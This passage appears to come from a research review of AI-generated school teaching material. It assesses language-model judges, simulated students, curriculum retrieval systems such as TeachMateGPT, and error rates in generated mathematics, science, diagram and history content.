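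All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but accuracy also depends on the standards. *From Learning Resources to Competencies* (2026) cites work by Kwak and Pardos in which accuracy varied between countries and languages and depended on how explicitly the prompt set out the standards.

### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that scores material in place of a human reviewer, which makes large evaluations practical. Oak National Academy used GPT-4o to score 4,985 Aila lessons on 24 criteria. To check the judge, Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation*, had qualified teachers rate 311 of the multiple-choice questions on one criterion, whether the wrong answers were close enough to the right one to be challenging.

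*Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*, by Clark, Henkel and colleagues, illustrates the criterion with example questions. Teachers gave top marks to a question about the outer edge of a circle, with the options circumference, radius, diameter and segment. They marked down a question about what the Atacama Desert is known for, with the options "being one of the driest places on Earth", a rainforest, snowy mountains and tropical beaches.

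GPT-4o scored lower than the teachers on 75% of questions, and the weighted kappa was only 0.17. Adding the teachers' reasons and some examples to the prompt raised kappa to 0.32 and exact matches from 19% to 27%. Even this modest gain may be overstated, because the team tested the new prompt on the same questions that the reasons and examples came from. Only one teacher rated each question, so it is unknown how well two teachers would have agreed.

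Oak's judge was too strict and the MathFish judge too lenient, so readers can't apply one standard correction to a model judge's scores. The form of the judging task seems to matter a good deal. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on second-language teaching, the judge received an expert's answer and yes-or-no criteria, and its kappa with human reviewers reached 0.746. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for personal judgment than a five-point scale, but this method requires someone to write the expert answers first.

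Two studies by largely the same team tested language models as judges of whole science lessons, and their results seem to conflict. In *Judging the Judges*, released in February 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 units on nine EQuIP criteria, giving reasons and suggestions with each score. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score, its reasons and its suggestions. This produced 324 evaluations and 648 expert verdicts on the scores.

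| Judge | Average score (0–3) | Experts agreed with score | Experts agreed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| All three | 2.66 | 69.6% | 86.1% |

The experts rejected about one in seven of the models' explanations, most often Claude's and least often Gemini's. They rejected 63% of Claude's scores but only 18% of its reasoning, so they mainly disagreed with how heavily it weighed faults. For example, Claude gave a grade 5 lesson on keeping water warm a score of 1 because pupils did not have to explain why their design worked. GPT-4o gave it a 2, with general praise and no specific evidence, and Gemini gave it a 3 and quoted the lesson.

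These agreement figures are much weaker evidence of the models' accuracy than they appear. He and colleagues deliberately chose units from respected programmes, so a judge that gave everything full marks would have looked accurate, and Gemini came close to doing so with an average of 2.96. The experts also saw each model's score before giving their own opinion, which may have drawn them towards it. The two experts agreed with each other only moderately at best, with a kappa of about 0.29 in physical science, 0.47 in life science and 0.49 in Earth science.

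SciEval avoids the second problem because its models had to predict scores that people had already assigned. It contains 273 lessons, which average about 5,900 words and are each scored on 13 criteria. GPT-4o-mini reached a weighted kappa of 0.04 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.06. The small open model Qwen3-4B did best with 0.16, and fine-tuning it on SciEval's own lessons raised this to 0.26. A reasoning version of Qwen had the highest accuracy of the untuned models, 54%, but its weighted kappa was zero, apparently because it kept giving the most common score.

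Small models and long documents explain some of these poor results, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. Neither study can show whether a judge would catch a bad lesson, because SciEval also uses material from reputable publishers. Only 6.5% of its scores between 1 and 3 are a 1, the mark for inadequate evidence. Generated drafts are likely to include a larger share of weak lessons.

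Some faults are common to model judges in general. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that they tend to score answers differently depending on their order and to favor text they wrote themselves. Repeating the test doesn't reveal such biases. In one study the paper reviews, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

Automated scores can also be so high that they no longer separate good models from better ones. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), automated judges rated 99.9% of GPT-5.2's mathematics problems solvable and 99.9% relevant to the unit, compared with 98.3% and 85.4% for problems written by people. Newer models may well write more relevant problems, or they may state the topic in words that a judge recognises. *VeriMath* (2026), in reviewing earlier systems, also stresses that solvability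 does not establish alignment.

### Testing a learner after the lesson

The most direct measure of a lesson's quality is what pupils can do after it that they couldn't do before. Measuring this requires classrooms, time and a fair test, so some researchers use a language model to simulate a student instead.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models teach, using 1,089 questions in seven subjects from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. Each question is linked to points on the official syllabus. A "teacher" model sees only those points, not the questions, so it cannot give away the answers. It teaches the points to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a conversation of up to 30 turns. The small model answers the examination questions before and after the conversation.

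In mathematics, the student started at 60.5% correct. The best teacher, Qwen3-235B, raised this by 7.63 points. Just listing the syllabus points in the student's instructions raised it by 4.37, and using the student model, Qwen2.5-7B, as its own teacher raised it by 6.01. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a teacher that knew more than the student. The results with GPT-5 as teacher show a different pattern in other subjects.

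| Subject | Correct before the lesson | Change with a list of syllabus points only | Change after a lesson from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.5% | +4.4 points | +7.1 points |
| History | 77.4% | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| Politics | 78.7% | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Biology | 78.3% | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Geography | 80.3% | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| Physics | 71.9% | −5.2 | −3.1 |
| Chemistry | 72.2% | −5.2 | −5.7 |

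Li, Song and colleagues suggest that pupils can apply knowledge directly in mathematics, history and politics, whereas physics and chemistry questions require them to interpret a complicated situation first. But scores fell in the same four subjects when the student model received only the bare list and no lesson, so the losses may instead reflect how this small model handles extra text in its instructions. Each subject also has only 125 to 175 questions, so differences of a point or two are unreliable.

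When the teacher models also received worked problems, the mathematics gain fell from 7.1 to 4.1 points with GPT-5 and from 7.6 to 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the transcripts, the teachers appear to have drifted into correcting answers to the examples and neglected the general idea. Human teachers often use examples, so the cause could be the teacher models, the simulated student or the conversation setup.

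A simulated student differs from a child in ways that matter for this test. Qwen2.5-7B could already answer most of the questions before the lesson. Teaching did not change the model, which answered again with the conversation still available to it, whereas a child has to remember the lesson next week. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), children hold misconceptions that persist from one question to the next, while a model's mistakes can be superficial departures from an expert's answer. Telling the model to act as a weaker pupil doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports earlier work in which such prompts lowered scores without reliably producing the errors that learners make. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that teachers who have dealt with simulated students find them too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated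 in their language.

*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, describes a system called Generative Students whose results correlated at 0.72 with data from real students. That could be enough to flag a badly written quiz question before a class sees it. But the correlation could be just as high if the simulated students found every question much easier than real students did, because it measures only whether the two sets of results rise and fall together.

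A simulator that works for one purpose may therefore fail at another, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) argues about the whole field. For TeachBench, someone would need to check whether the lessons that most help Qwen2.5-7B also most help pupils. Li, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student may not reflect how varied human learners are, and they did not include human teachers for comparison. Until someone runs that check, a developer can use the scores to choose which model to try in a classroom, but a school can't use them to predict how much its pupils would learn.

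## Does giving the model the curriculum keep its output on the curriculum?

A model given the official textbook or syllabus usually writes material that is closer to the source's topics and wording. There is weaker evidence that the material also becomes more correct or better for teaching, partly because many studies measured little besides how well it matched the source. Errors in these systems often begin in a step before the model writes anything.

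### From a textbook to ten questions

Suppose a teacher in Bangladesh asks for ten multiple-choice questions on circuits and current electricity. The national Class 8 science textbook covers this topic in chapter 9, which is nine pages long. In *TeachMateGPT*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for this book.

TeachMateGPT first turns the textbook pages into text, extracting it directly from the PDF where it can and otherwise using GPT-4o to transcribe an image of the page. Transcription can skip part of a page or garble a formula, and every later step then uses the faulty text. The system also drops diagrams or reduces them to text, so none of the ten questions can test whether pupils can read a circuit diagram. This is a serious loss in this chapter because questions based on figures are standard in the national examinations.

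Next, the software splits the text into passages. A simple splitter cuts after a set number of characters, with some overlap, which can separate a worked example from its explanation. TeachMateGPT instead cuts along chapters, lessons and sections. It stores the whole book as 793 passages in three sizes, from about 1,100 to 3,600 characters. It also records which passages are neighbours and which belong to the same lesson, so a search can extend from one passage to related ones.

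An embedding model then turns each passage, and the teacher's request, into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The search picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the request's vector, often measured by cosine similarity.

Closeness can lead to the wrong chapter. Chapter 6 covers the structure of the atom, so it probably mentions electrons and charge, and a passage from it could rank above one from chapter 9. One remedy, which *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes for a university system, is to label every passage with its chapter and search only the right ones. TeachMateGPT adds an ordinary word search, which is better at finding exact scientific terms, and merges the two rankings with this formula:

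score of a passage = w₁ / (k + rank in search 1) + w₂ / (k + rank in search 2)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each search counts, and the constant k keeps a first place in one search from deciding the result on its own. With both weights at 1 and k at 60, a common choice, a passage that ranks third in both searches scores 2/63 = 0.032. It ranks above a passage that comes first in one search and twentieth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.029.

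A passage can also come from the right chapter but have the wrong depth. If the teacher wants pupils to calculate resistance, the closest passage may be the one that defines it, because a definition repeats the key word while a worked calculation consists mostly of numbers. The model then writes ten questions about definitions, which are on topic but don't give pupils practice in calculating. The search may also return several passages from the same page, so the ten questions cover only a small part of the chapter.

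The model now receives the request, the chosen passages and instructions about format, and it writes the questions. It can still add facts from its training, even if the instructions forbid this. Many systems therefore finish by having a model check each question against the passages. This can catch an invented fact, but it will probably miss a scanning error, since the question will match the faulty passage. A question from the wrong chapter can pass for the same reason, unless the check also compares it with the teacher's request.

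### Retrieval against plain prompting in Malaysia

*Automated Generation of Curriculum-Aligned Multiple-Choice Questions for Malaysian Secondary Mathematics*, released in August 2025, compared plain prompts with retrieval. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions in Malay with each of four methods, all on rational numbers, the first chapter of the first year of secondary school. The two plain prompts named only the school year and the topic, and one also forced the output into a fixed format. The two retrieval systems searched 84 pages of teacher-prepared notes. One used LangChain, a standard software toolkit, and the other used custom code to split the notes, relying on fonts and page positions to keep worked examples whole.

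The researchers scored the questions against a different document, the official one-page teaching plan for the chapter. Each question's similarity score is its highest cosine similarity to any learning standard in the plan. For the "validity" score, the researchers gave a separate retrieval system only the plan, and counted a question as valid if the system found relevant text and produced a plausible answer.

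| Method | Average similarity to the nearest standard | Questions counted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, fixed format | 0.58 | 15% |
| Plain prompt | 0.55 | 12% |
| Retrieval with LangChain | 0.86 | 92% |
| Retrieval with custom splitting | 0.89 | 96% |

The gain in similarity is large, but the validity figures probably understate how well plain prompting worked. The published examples from the plain prompts ask for the definition of an integer and the value of 5 + (−3). Both questions belong in the chapter, because the plan contains standards on describing integers and on adding and subtracting them, although the sum doesn't mention the number line that the plan specifies. One retrieval example asks for −1 − (−4), which is much the same task, but it begins "Based on Example 5(d) in the notes". The retrieval questions tended to reuse the phrasing of the notes, which may account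 for part of their higher scores.

The Malaysian study acknowledges that neither measure captures the level of thinking a question requires. One standard requires pupils to recognise and describe integers and another to solve problems with them, and a question asking for a definition could score well on similarity without testing problem-solving. The LangChain questions were sometimes too simple. The researchers did all the scoring with software and left a review by mathematics teachers for later. They also did not test the simplest form of grounding, pasting the one-page plan into the prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that a model needs information about the curriculum, but it doesn't establish that the model needs a search system to get it. The four-point difference between the two retrieval systems is small enough to be chance.

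### What models know without the textbook

The benefit of grounding depends on what the model already knows. Sharma, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pustak AI* with 739 exercise questions from India's national English and science textbooks for grades 6 to 8. Models answered the questions with and without the chapter text. The main measure was F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 1.

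Without the chapter, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.32 in English and 0.47 in science. It scored 0.89 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, although its training data may have included those questions. The model did worse in English than in science because the English questions depend on a particular story. One asks why a little man grants a boy called Patrick a wish, and a model without the story can only guess, whereas grade 7 science is covered in many other texts. The science answers also scored 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 0.78 for the English answers, so some of them were probably right but worded differently.

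Scores improved when the models received the chapter. Sharma and colleagues supplied the full, correct chapter each time, so their result measures the value of having the text but not the risk that a search picks the wrong passage. They also tested the models on answering existing questions, not on writing new material.

Sharma and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of words in an answer that also appear in the chapter, which can mislead. Llama 4 Scout scored about 0.87 in science, but only 0.53 when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The researchers attribute the drop to invented details. That may be part of the reason, but a model that explains its reasoning also uses more words of its own, so its score would fall even if every statement were true. An explanation that a teacher would want for a class could score lower than a sentence copied from the book.

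### When the textbook says too little

A search returns the closest passages it can find, even if none is relevant. *New Curriculum, New Chance* (Kloker, Bukoli and Kateete, 2024) reports this problem in a prototype lesson planner for Ugandan secondary schools. The team built it because a new curriculum had made teachers' existing plans obsolete. It searched government-approved textbooks in history, mathematics and computing, then wrote a plan in the official format. The team instructed the model, made by Cohere, to use only the retrieved text.

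Kloker and colleagues generated eight plans per subject, each for one lesson with more than 60 pupils. For the topic "Kenya", the prototype produced a history lesson about "Mukasa". The textbook had less than a page on Kenya, and the model invented material to fill the gap. They expect a well-prepared teacher to notice such a plan at once, but a busy one might teach it.

Three raters scored the 24 plans on a protocol developed in Rwanda, and the average was between 75% and 80%. Every plan scored at least 65%, including the one on the wrong topic. A plan can evidently earn most of the marks for its structure and teaching methods even if it misses the subject of the lesson, so the scores are poor evidence of alignment.

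Kloker and colleagues also point out that no human-written plan in an earlier Rwandan study scored above 50%. The comparison favours the software, which always fills in every section of the official form and so gets full marks on criteria that only require a section to be present. Its plans still averaged 75% on the remaining criteria, but different people had rated the Rwandan plans, in another country and using a slightly different version of the protocol. Kloker and colleagues' study didn't include plans from the same model without the textbooks, so it can't show how much retrieval contributed. Its raters were university lecturers rather than teachers with everyday experience of these classes.

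### Refusing to write

TeachMateGPT has a rule for thin evidence. After the search, it works out which share of the requested concepts appears in the retrieved passages:

coverage = requested concepts found in the passages / all requested concepts

Coverage is the share of the concepts in a request that the passages mention. If the request involves current, voltage, resistance and fuses, and the passages mention only the first three, coverage is 0.75. If coverage is below a set threshold, the system writes nothing and asks the teacher for a more specific request. Faria and colleagues tested the system on 16 clearly worded science requests. It refused two, and average coverage was 0.72. Without the threshold rule, it answered all 16, and average coverage fell to 0.65. With vector search alone, it refused five. This suggests that word search finds passages that vector search misses, although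 16 requests are too few to measure the difference well.

Faria and colleagues did not check whether the refusals were right. The book may have lacked the material, or the search may have missed it because of a scanning error or a synonym. A wrong refusal wastes some of the teacher's time, but at least it is obvious, unlike an invented lesson. But coverage alone might not have stopped the Kenya plan, because it measures only whether a concept appears, not how much material the book has on it. Showing teachers how many textbook pages the search found, as Kloker and colleagues propose, would be a useful addition.

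### What three teachers thought of TeachMateGPT

Once TeachMateGPT has enough evidence, GPT-4o mini writes multiple-choice questions or "creative questions", a Bangladeshi examination format. A creative question describes a situation, then tests knowledge, comprehension, application and higher-order thinking in four parts. A final check scores each item on how well the passages support it, how relevant it is and how likely it is to contain invented content. Weak items are flagged, and the teacher, who also sees the passages and their source, decides what to do with them.

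Faria and colleagues compared the full system with simple retrieval and with versions that lacked one component. GPT-4.1 scored faithfulness, which *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) defines as the proportion of claims that the retrieved text supports. Three practising science teachers rated a sample from 1 to 5 without knowing which version produced each item.

| Measure | Simple retrieval | Full system | Without the curriculum index | Without the final check |
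|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the passages (0–1) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Relevance to the request (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pedagogical alignment, rated by teachers (1–5) | 2.40 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 3.25 |
| Overall usefulness, rated by teachers (1–5) | 2.00 | 4.80 | 3.95 | 3.55 |

Access to the curriculum was not enough. Simple retrieval also had the textbook, but the teachers rated its items 2 out of 5 for usefulness, a score that means major revisions are needed before classroom use. Of the components, the index seems to have helped most with finding relevant text, since removing it lowered relevance the most.

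Without the final check, faithfulness fell from 0.96 to 0.79 and the teachers' rating for alignment fell from 4.90 to 3.25. These drops are harder to interpret because, according to the paper, the check flags items without changing or removing them, so leaving it out should not make the items worse. The full system's sample may have contained only items that passed the check. If so, part of its lead comes from leaving out weaker items, which a teacher using the tool would still see.

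Writing instructions mattered too. At first, only 7.1% of the creative questions passed the system's format rules, but all of them passed after the team adjusted how the model told the story. The textbook supplied the science but not guidance on how to write a good scenario. The business-school system explicitly separates content from style, with course material in the search index and the teaching style in the prompt.

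The teachers' ratings are the best evidence in this group of studies that a grounded system can produce usable material, because practising teachers rated the material blind. But there were only three teachers, and the builders ran every version, including the four rival retrieval methods that TeachMateGPT outscored. The builders did not test plain prompting, so we can't tell from the ratings how much better the full system is than a chatbot with no textbook.

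### A closer topic, but not always a better question

Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automatic Question Generation*, provide a cleaner test of what retrieval adds. They had models write questions for passages from India's national textbooks for grades 6 to 12, in history, geography, economics, environmental studies and science. GPT-4 received five example questions, either alone or with five further documents found by a search. They also tested BART, a much smaller model they had trained on questions from the same textbooks, with and without the extra documents. Three high school teachers and two pupils rated the results from 1 to 5.

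| Method | Relevance to the passage | Complexity | Answerable from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with five examples | 4.03 | 3.78 | 3.24 |
| GPT-4 with five examples and retrieval | 4.25 | 4.02 | 3.20 |
| BART after training | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.15 |
| BART after training, with retrieval | 3.70 | 3.74 | 2.90 |

With both models, retrieval made the questions a little more relevant and more demanding. It did not make them easier to answer from the passage, and with BART it made them clearly harder to answer that way. This is probably because the model drew on the additional documents, so pupils who had read only the original passage lacked some of the information. Even if every question on a worksheet is on topic, pupils may be unable to answer some of them from the passage.

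These gains of 0.1 to 0.2 points are much smaller than the jump in the Malaysian study, probably mainly because the starting points differed. The Malaysian study started from prompts that contained nothing from the curriculum, whereas Maity and colleagues always gave the model the relevant passage, so retrieval could only add to it. Most of the benefit appears to come from giving the model that passage.

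Material generated with a textbook can also be much more relevant than accurate. In *Small Models, Big Support*, Reza, Mazur and colleagues (2025) gave three small models textbook chapters, sample exercises and a retrieval system, and had them write five laboratory exercises for a college physics course in Montreal. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to score the exercises from 1 to 5. The small models got 4.2 to 4.6 for relevance, but only 3.0 to 3.4 for accuracy and 2.2 to 3.4 for completeness. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 5.0, 4.2 and 5.0 on the same measures. Using one Gemini model to score another may have inflated the larger model's scores, and five exercises is a small sample, but the small models' own scores show the same gap between relevance and accuracy.

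*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) warns that a retrieval system can score well on its own metric without helping students learn, for example if its search doesn't suit the way they ask questions.

### Retrieval, long prompts and further training

School systems can also put whole chapters into the prompt or train the model further on their own material. None of these studies compares all three approaches with the same model on the same task. Maity and colleagues come closest. Their trained models scored lower for relevance (3.60 and 3.92) than GPT-4 given seven examples (4.08), but GPT-4 is a far larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training.

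According to *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), further training can teach a model a course's terms and style, while retrieval supplies text that a reader can trace to its source. Training on a small set of course material can also make the model memorise the examples or lose earlier abilities. Training on teacher-checked examples contributed to a large gain in Christ and colleagues' word problems, which suggests that further training works for a narrow and repetitive format. Retrieval is easier to update when a syllabus changes, because staff only need to replace the document and rebuild the index.

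Retrieval may be unnecessary when the source is short. Nine pages on electricity fit easily into a current model's prompt, so a teacher who wants ten questions on that chapter can include the whole chapter. Retrieval becomes necessary when the source is many textbooks, or when nobody knows in advance which page is relevant.

Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, measured how the amount of text affects retrieval. They mainly tested products built by other organisations, unlike the teams behind the Malaysian, Ugandan and Bangladeshi systems. One was OpenAI's file search, which uses vectors. The other was Microsoft's GraphRAG, which uses a language model to turn a book into a network of people, places and concepts and summarise its parts. GraphRAG can search the network near a particular concept (local mode) or combine summaries from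 the whole book (global mode).

Jain and colleagues used secondary-school textbooks with altered facts so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. In one altered passage, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared. An answer to any of the 3,005 multiple-choice questions counted as correct only if it followed the altered book. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions with three amounts of text to search: the relevant passage alone (about 315 words), 30 passages around it (about 9,500 words), or the entire book.

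With one passage or 30, all the systems scored high, and OpenAI's simpler search generally led. With whole books of about 150,000 words or more, GraphRAG's local mode did best. The model mostly followed the textbook, even against its own training, when the prompt included the relevant text. Finding a single fact in a long book was harder. However, the prompt included an explicit statement that the source was authoritative, which a teacher might not think to write. For the questions on electricity, the result supports restricting the search to the chapter before building a more elaborate index.

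That index is slow to build and query. In a separate test on literature, history, science and computing texts, GraphRAG needed about 36 minutes and 4,000 calls to a language model to prepare the material, compared with 11 seconds for OpenAI's search. It then took 37 to 70 seconds to answer a question, while OpenAI's search took about 5. However, GraphRAG's global mode gave fuller answers to broad questions, such as what a chapel represents in *Moby-Dick*, according to the small model that judged them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the extra time and computation are worthwhile for a text that many classes will share over several years, and that simple search is enough for quick factual questions.

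## How accurate is generated material across school subjects?

Recent models seldom answer school mathematics and science questions incorrectly. They more often produce confusing worked solutions, questions with two defensible answers, problems with a number missing, and diagrams with misplaced labels. Almost no studies have counted errors in history or civics material. Invented quotations are harder to catch than wrong answer keys, because a teacher will find a wrong key by working through the quiz but has to search for a quotation to learn that it is fake.

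### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each quiz question right with probability 0.98, and a mistake in one question doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. The probability that a 20-question quiz contains no errors is then

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one quiz in three needs a correction. For a 95% chance of a clean quiz, the model could make only about one mistake in 390 questions.

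Errors may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a topic might get every question on it wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. Each task came in four slightly different versions, and each model answered every version six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each (16 right answers) averaged only 86%.

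Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given version of a question correctly four times running. If its errors on the four versions were independent, it would do this for all four 77% of the time (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%, so errors on different questions were close to independent even when the questions were near copies. Errors on repeated tries at the same question were not independent, and about half of the models' shortfall came from questions they got wrong all six times. A teacher who has a model answer its own quiz again will therefore catch inconsistent answers but not the ones it gets wrong every time.

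Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and they had the models only answer questions, not write them. Their percentages therefore don't apply to worksheets.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has the most detailed evidence. Christ and colleagues also sorted the failures in their word problems for grades 3 to 5 by type. Multiplying their published shares gives a rough error rate for each model.

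| Model | Problems | Unsolvable | Wrong final answer | Right answer, faulty or confusing working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | 250 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,000 | 2.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

In one unsolvable problem, Maria is baking batches of cookies that each need 2 1/6 cups of flour. She has 3 1/6 cups and needs to know how much more to buy, but the problem never gives the number of batches. In a typical case of confusing working, 378 pencils are shared among 14 classrooms. The solution first gives "27 with a remainder", then repeats the check half a dozen times before reaching a remainder of zero. The final answer is right, but the working is unsuitable for a nine-year-old.

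These rates are approximate because they come from the same fallible model judge as the overall pass rates. When pairs of teachers reviewed about 3,000 problems from an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, they agreed 90% of the time on whether a problem was solvable, but only 77% of the time on whether its solution was accurate. Every model in the table received eight good examples with each request. A teacher's one-line prompt includes no examples, so the error rate in the resulting material could well be higher.

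Human-written material has errors too. Christ and colleagues found two unsolvable problems among 1,027 in an existing collection and had to rewrite several more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. The researchers caught them by rechecking every question on which no more than one model's answer matched the key. A school could check its own tests the same way, whoever wrote them.

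In classrooms, fourth-graders solved 71% of problems from Christ and colleagues' filtered version of Qwen 3 30B and 68% of human-written ones, and preferred the generated problem 64% of the time. Teachers had screened the worksheets first, so these results are for reviewed material. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers identified no mathematical errors in their final problems. But they asked for clearer mathematics or different vocabulary 25 times and criticised the choice of numbers 16 times, for instance by changing $6 to $6.67. Students made 18 comments about unclear mathematics, including one from a student who "couldn't figure out if it was a positive or negative".

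Error rates for explanations vary widely. In a British trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM, human tutors found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages it drafted (0.1%), according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). One draft gave a pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor changed to 3. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found at least one error in 7% of 2,389 pieces of feedback on university statistics answers.

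The length and purpose of the text may account for part of this gap. A tutoring message such as "Can you show me how you got that?" makes no claim that could be false, while feedback on an exam answer has to judge the answer and explain the judgement. The statistics errors were also concentrated in certain tasks. Feedback on 13 of the 38 tasks contained no errors, while two tasks each had more than 30 faulty pieces of feedback. In one common mistake, the model assumed the wrong scale for a variable in a regression. A teacher who reads some of the feedback on each task would probably notice such a pattern, but one who samples at random across all tasks might miss it.

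### Diagrams

Errors are much more common in diagrams than in text. A language model usually draws a figure by writing code that other software turns into a picture. In *DiagramIR* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), people checked 386 geometry diagrams that teachers had requested from Coteach, an AI assistant for mathematics teachers.

| Fault | Faulty diagrams, out of those the check applied to | Share |
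|---|---|---|
| Lengths or areas out of proportion to their labels | 50 of 141 | 35% |
| Overlapping parts that make the diagram hard to read | 89 of 386 | 23% |
| Angle that doesn't match its label | 10 of 46 | 22% |
| Label attached to the wrong part | 40 of 231 | 17% |
| Part of the diagram cut off | 41 of 386 | 11% |
| Parts too small to read | 17 of 386 | 4% |

Errors in proportion matter least, because textbooks often print figures that are "not to scale". A misplaced label is worse, since pupils may use the correct method on the wrong side and get the wrong answer.

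Models are also poor at spotting these faults. When GPT-5 received both the picture and its code, its agreement with human reviewers about overlapping parts had a kappa of only 0.32. Kumar and colleagues raised this to 0.61 by having the model translate the code into a list of shapes and coordinates, which ordinary software then checked against fixed rules. The method still missed 28 of the 89 diagrams with overlapping parts.

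*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that visual mistakes will outlast many others. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Reading a picture is a different skill from drawing one, but a model needs to read pictures accurately to check the ones it draws.

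*Exploring Agentic Workflows for Generating High Quality Math Visual Aids* (Malik and Khetan, 2026) cites a success rate of 73.9% for the best models on middle-school mathematics diagrams. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026), which compared eleven models, found that they can now readily draw ordinary plane geometry, but that statistical charts and diagrams of transformations remain difficult. Even the best code-writing models failed to produce 7% to 29% of their diagrams because the code didn't run. A missing diagram does less harm than a wrong one because the teacher notices it at once.

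### Science

Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote questions and answers for the Next Generation Science Standards. Ambarwati, who had taught science for ten years and did not help generate the questions, reviewed 240 of them. She found no wrong answers and four questions that did not match their standard.

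With no errors in 240 questions, the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%. At 1.2%, roughly one 20-question quiz in five would contain a mistake. The questions had also passed several filters. Software rejected 4,433 middle-school candidates, about four for every one it passed on to a panel of three model judges, and the researchers dropped any question on which the judges disagreed. Many of the rejected questions were probably near-duplicates or at the wrong reading level, so 4,433 isn't a count of false answers. But a teacher who takes the first 20 questions from a chatbot gets none of this filtering.

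The reviewed questions also left out some tasks that science lessons require, and these are the kinds of task in which models are weakest. None of the questions included a diagram or graph, and none asked pupils to interpret data.

Less filtered material had more faults. In *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2025), 34 university students in Zurich requested physics problems while preparing for an exam. The system produced 543 problems after only basic checks, and Kortemeyer, an experienced physics instructor, assessed them all. The paper's rule for which measures had enough data implies that at least 30 problems were unsolvable, at least 30 had a wrong stored answer, and at least 30 multiple-choice problems didn't have exactly one valid option. These groups may overlap. Each of the first two is at least 5.5% of all the problems, and the third is more than 5.5% of the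 multiple-choice problems.

Only five problems did not follow the textbook, including one on cell division, and only one used an unrealistic value, a five-tonne freight train. Students complained about occasional wrong answer keys and the lack of circuit diagrams.

Multiple-choice questions can also fail when every fact in them is true. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the questions generated for university data science courses did not meet the instructors' objectives. Not all of these questions contained errors, but the examples include a made-up concept, a question with no correct option and another with two defensible ones. One question had no correct option even though the instructors had supplied the course materials.

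### History, civics and invented sources

Very few studies seem to count errors in generated history and civics lessons. Trust and colleagues examined the level of thinking in civics plans, not their factual accuracy, and TeachBench's history result measures what a simulated student gained. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) is more relevant because it tests whether models repeat distorted accounts of 20th- and 21st-century events, but it doesn't test lessons, and a language model did the scoring.

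Accuracy is hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide what counts as an error. A teacher can recalculate the answer to a sum, but historians dispute many events, and a one-sided account may consist entirely of true sentences. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, warns of plausible but false historical claims and accounts that overlook marginalised voices. It gives no error rate for either.

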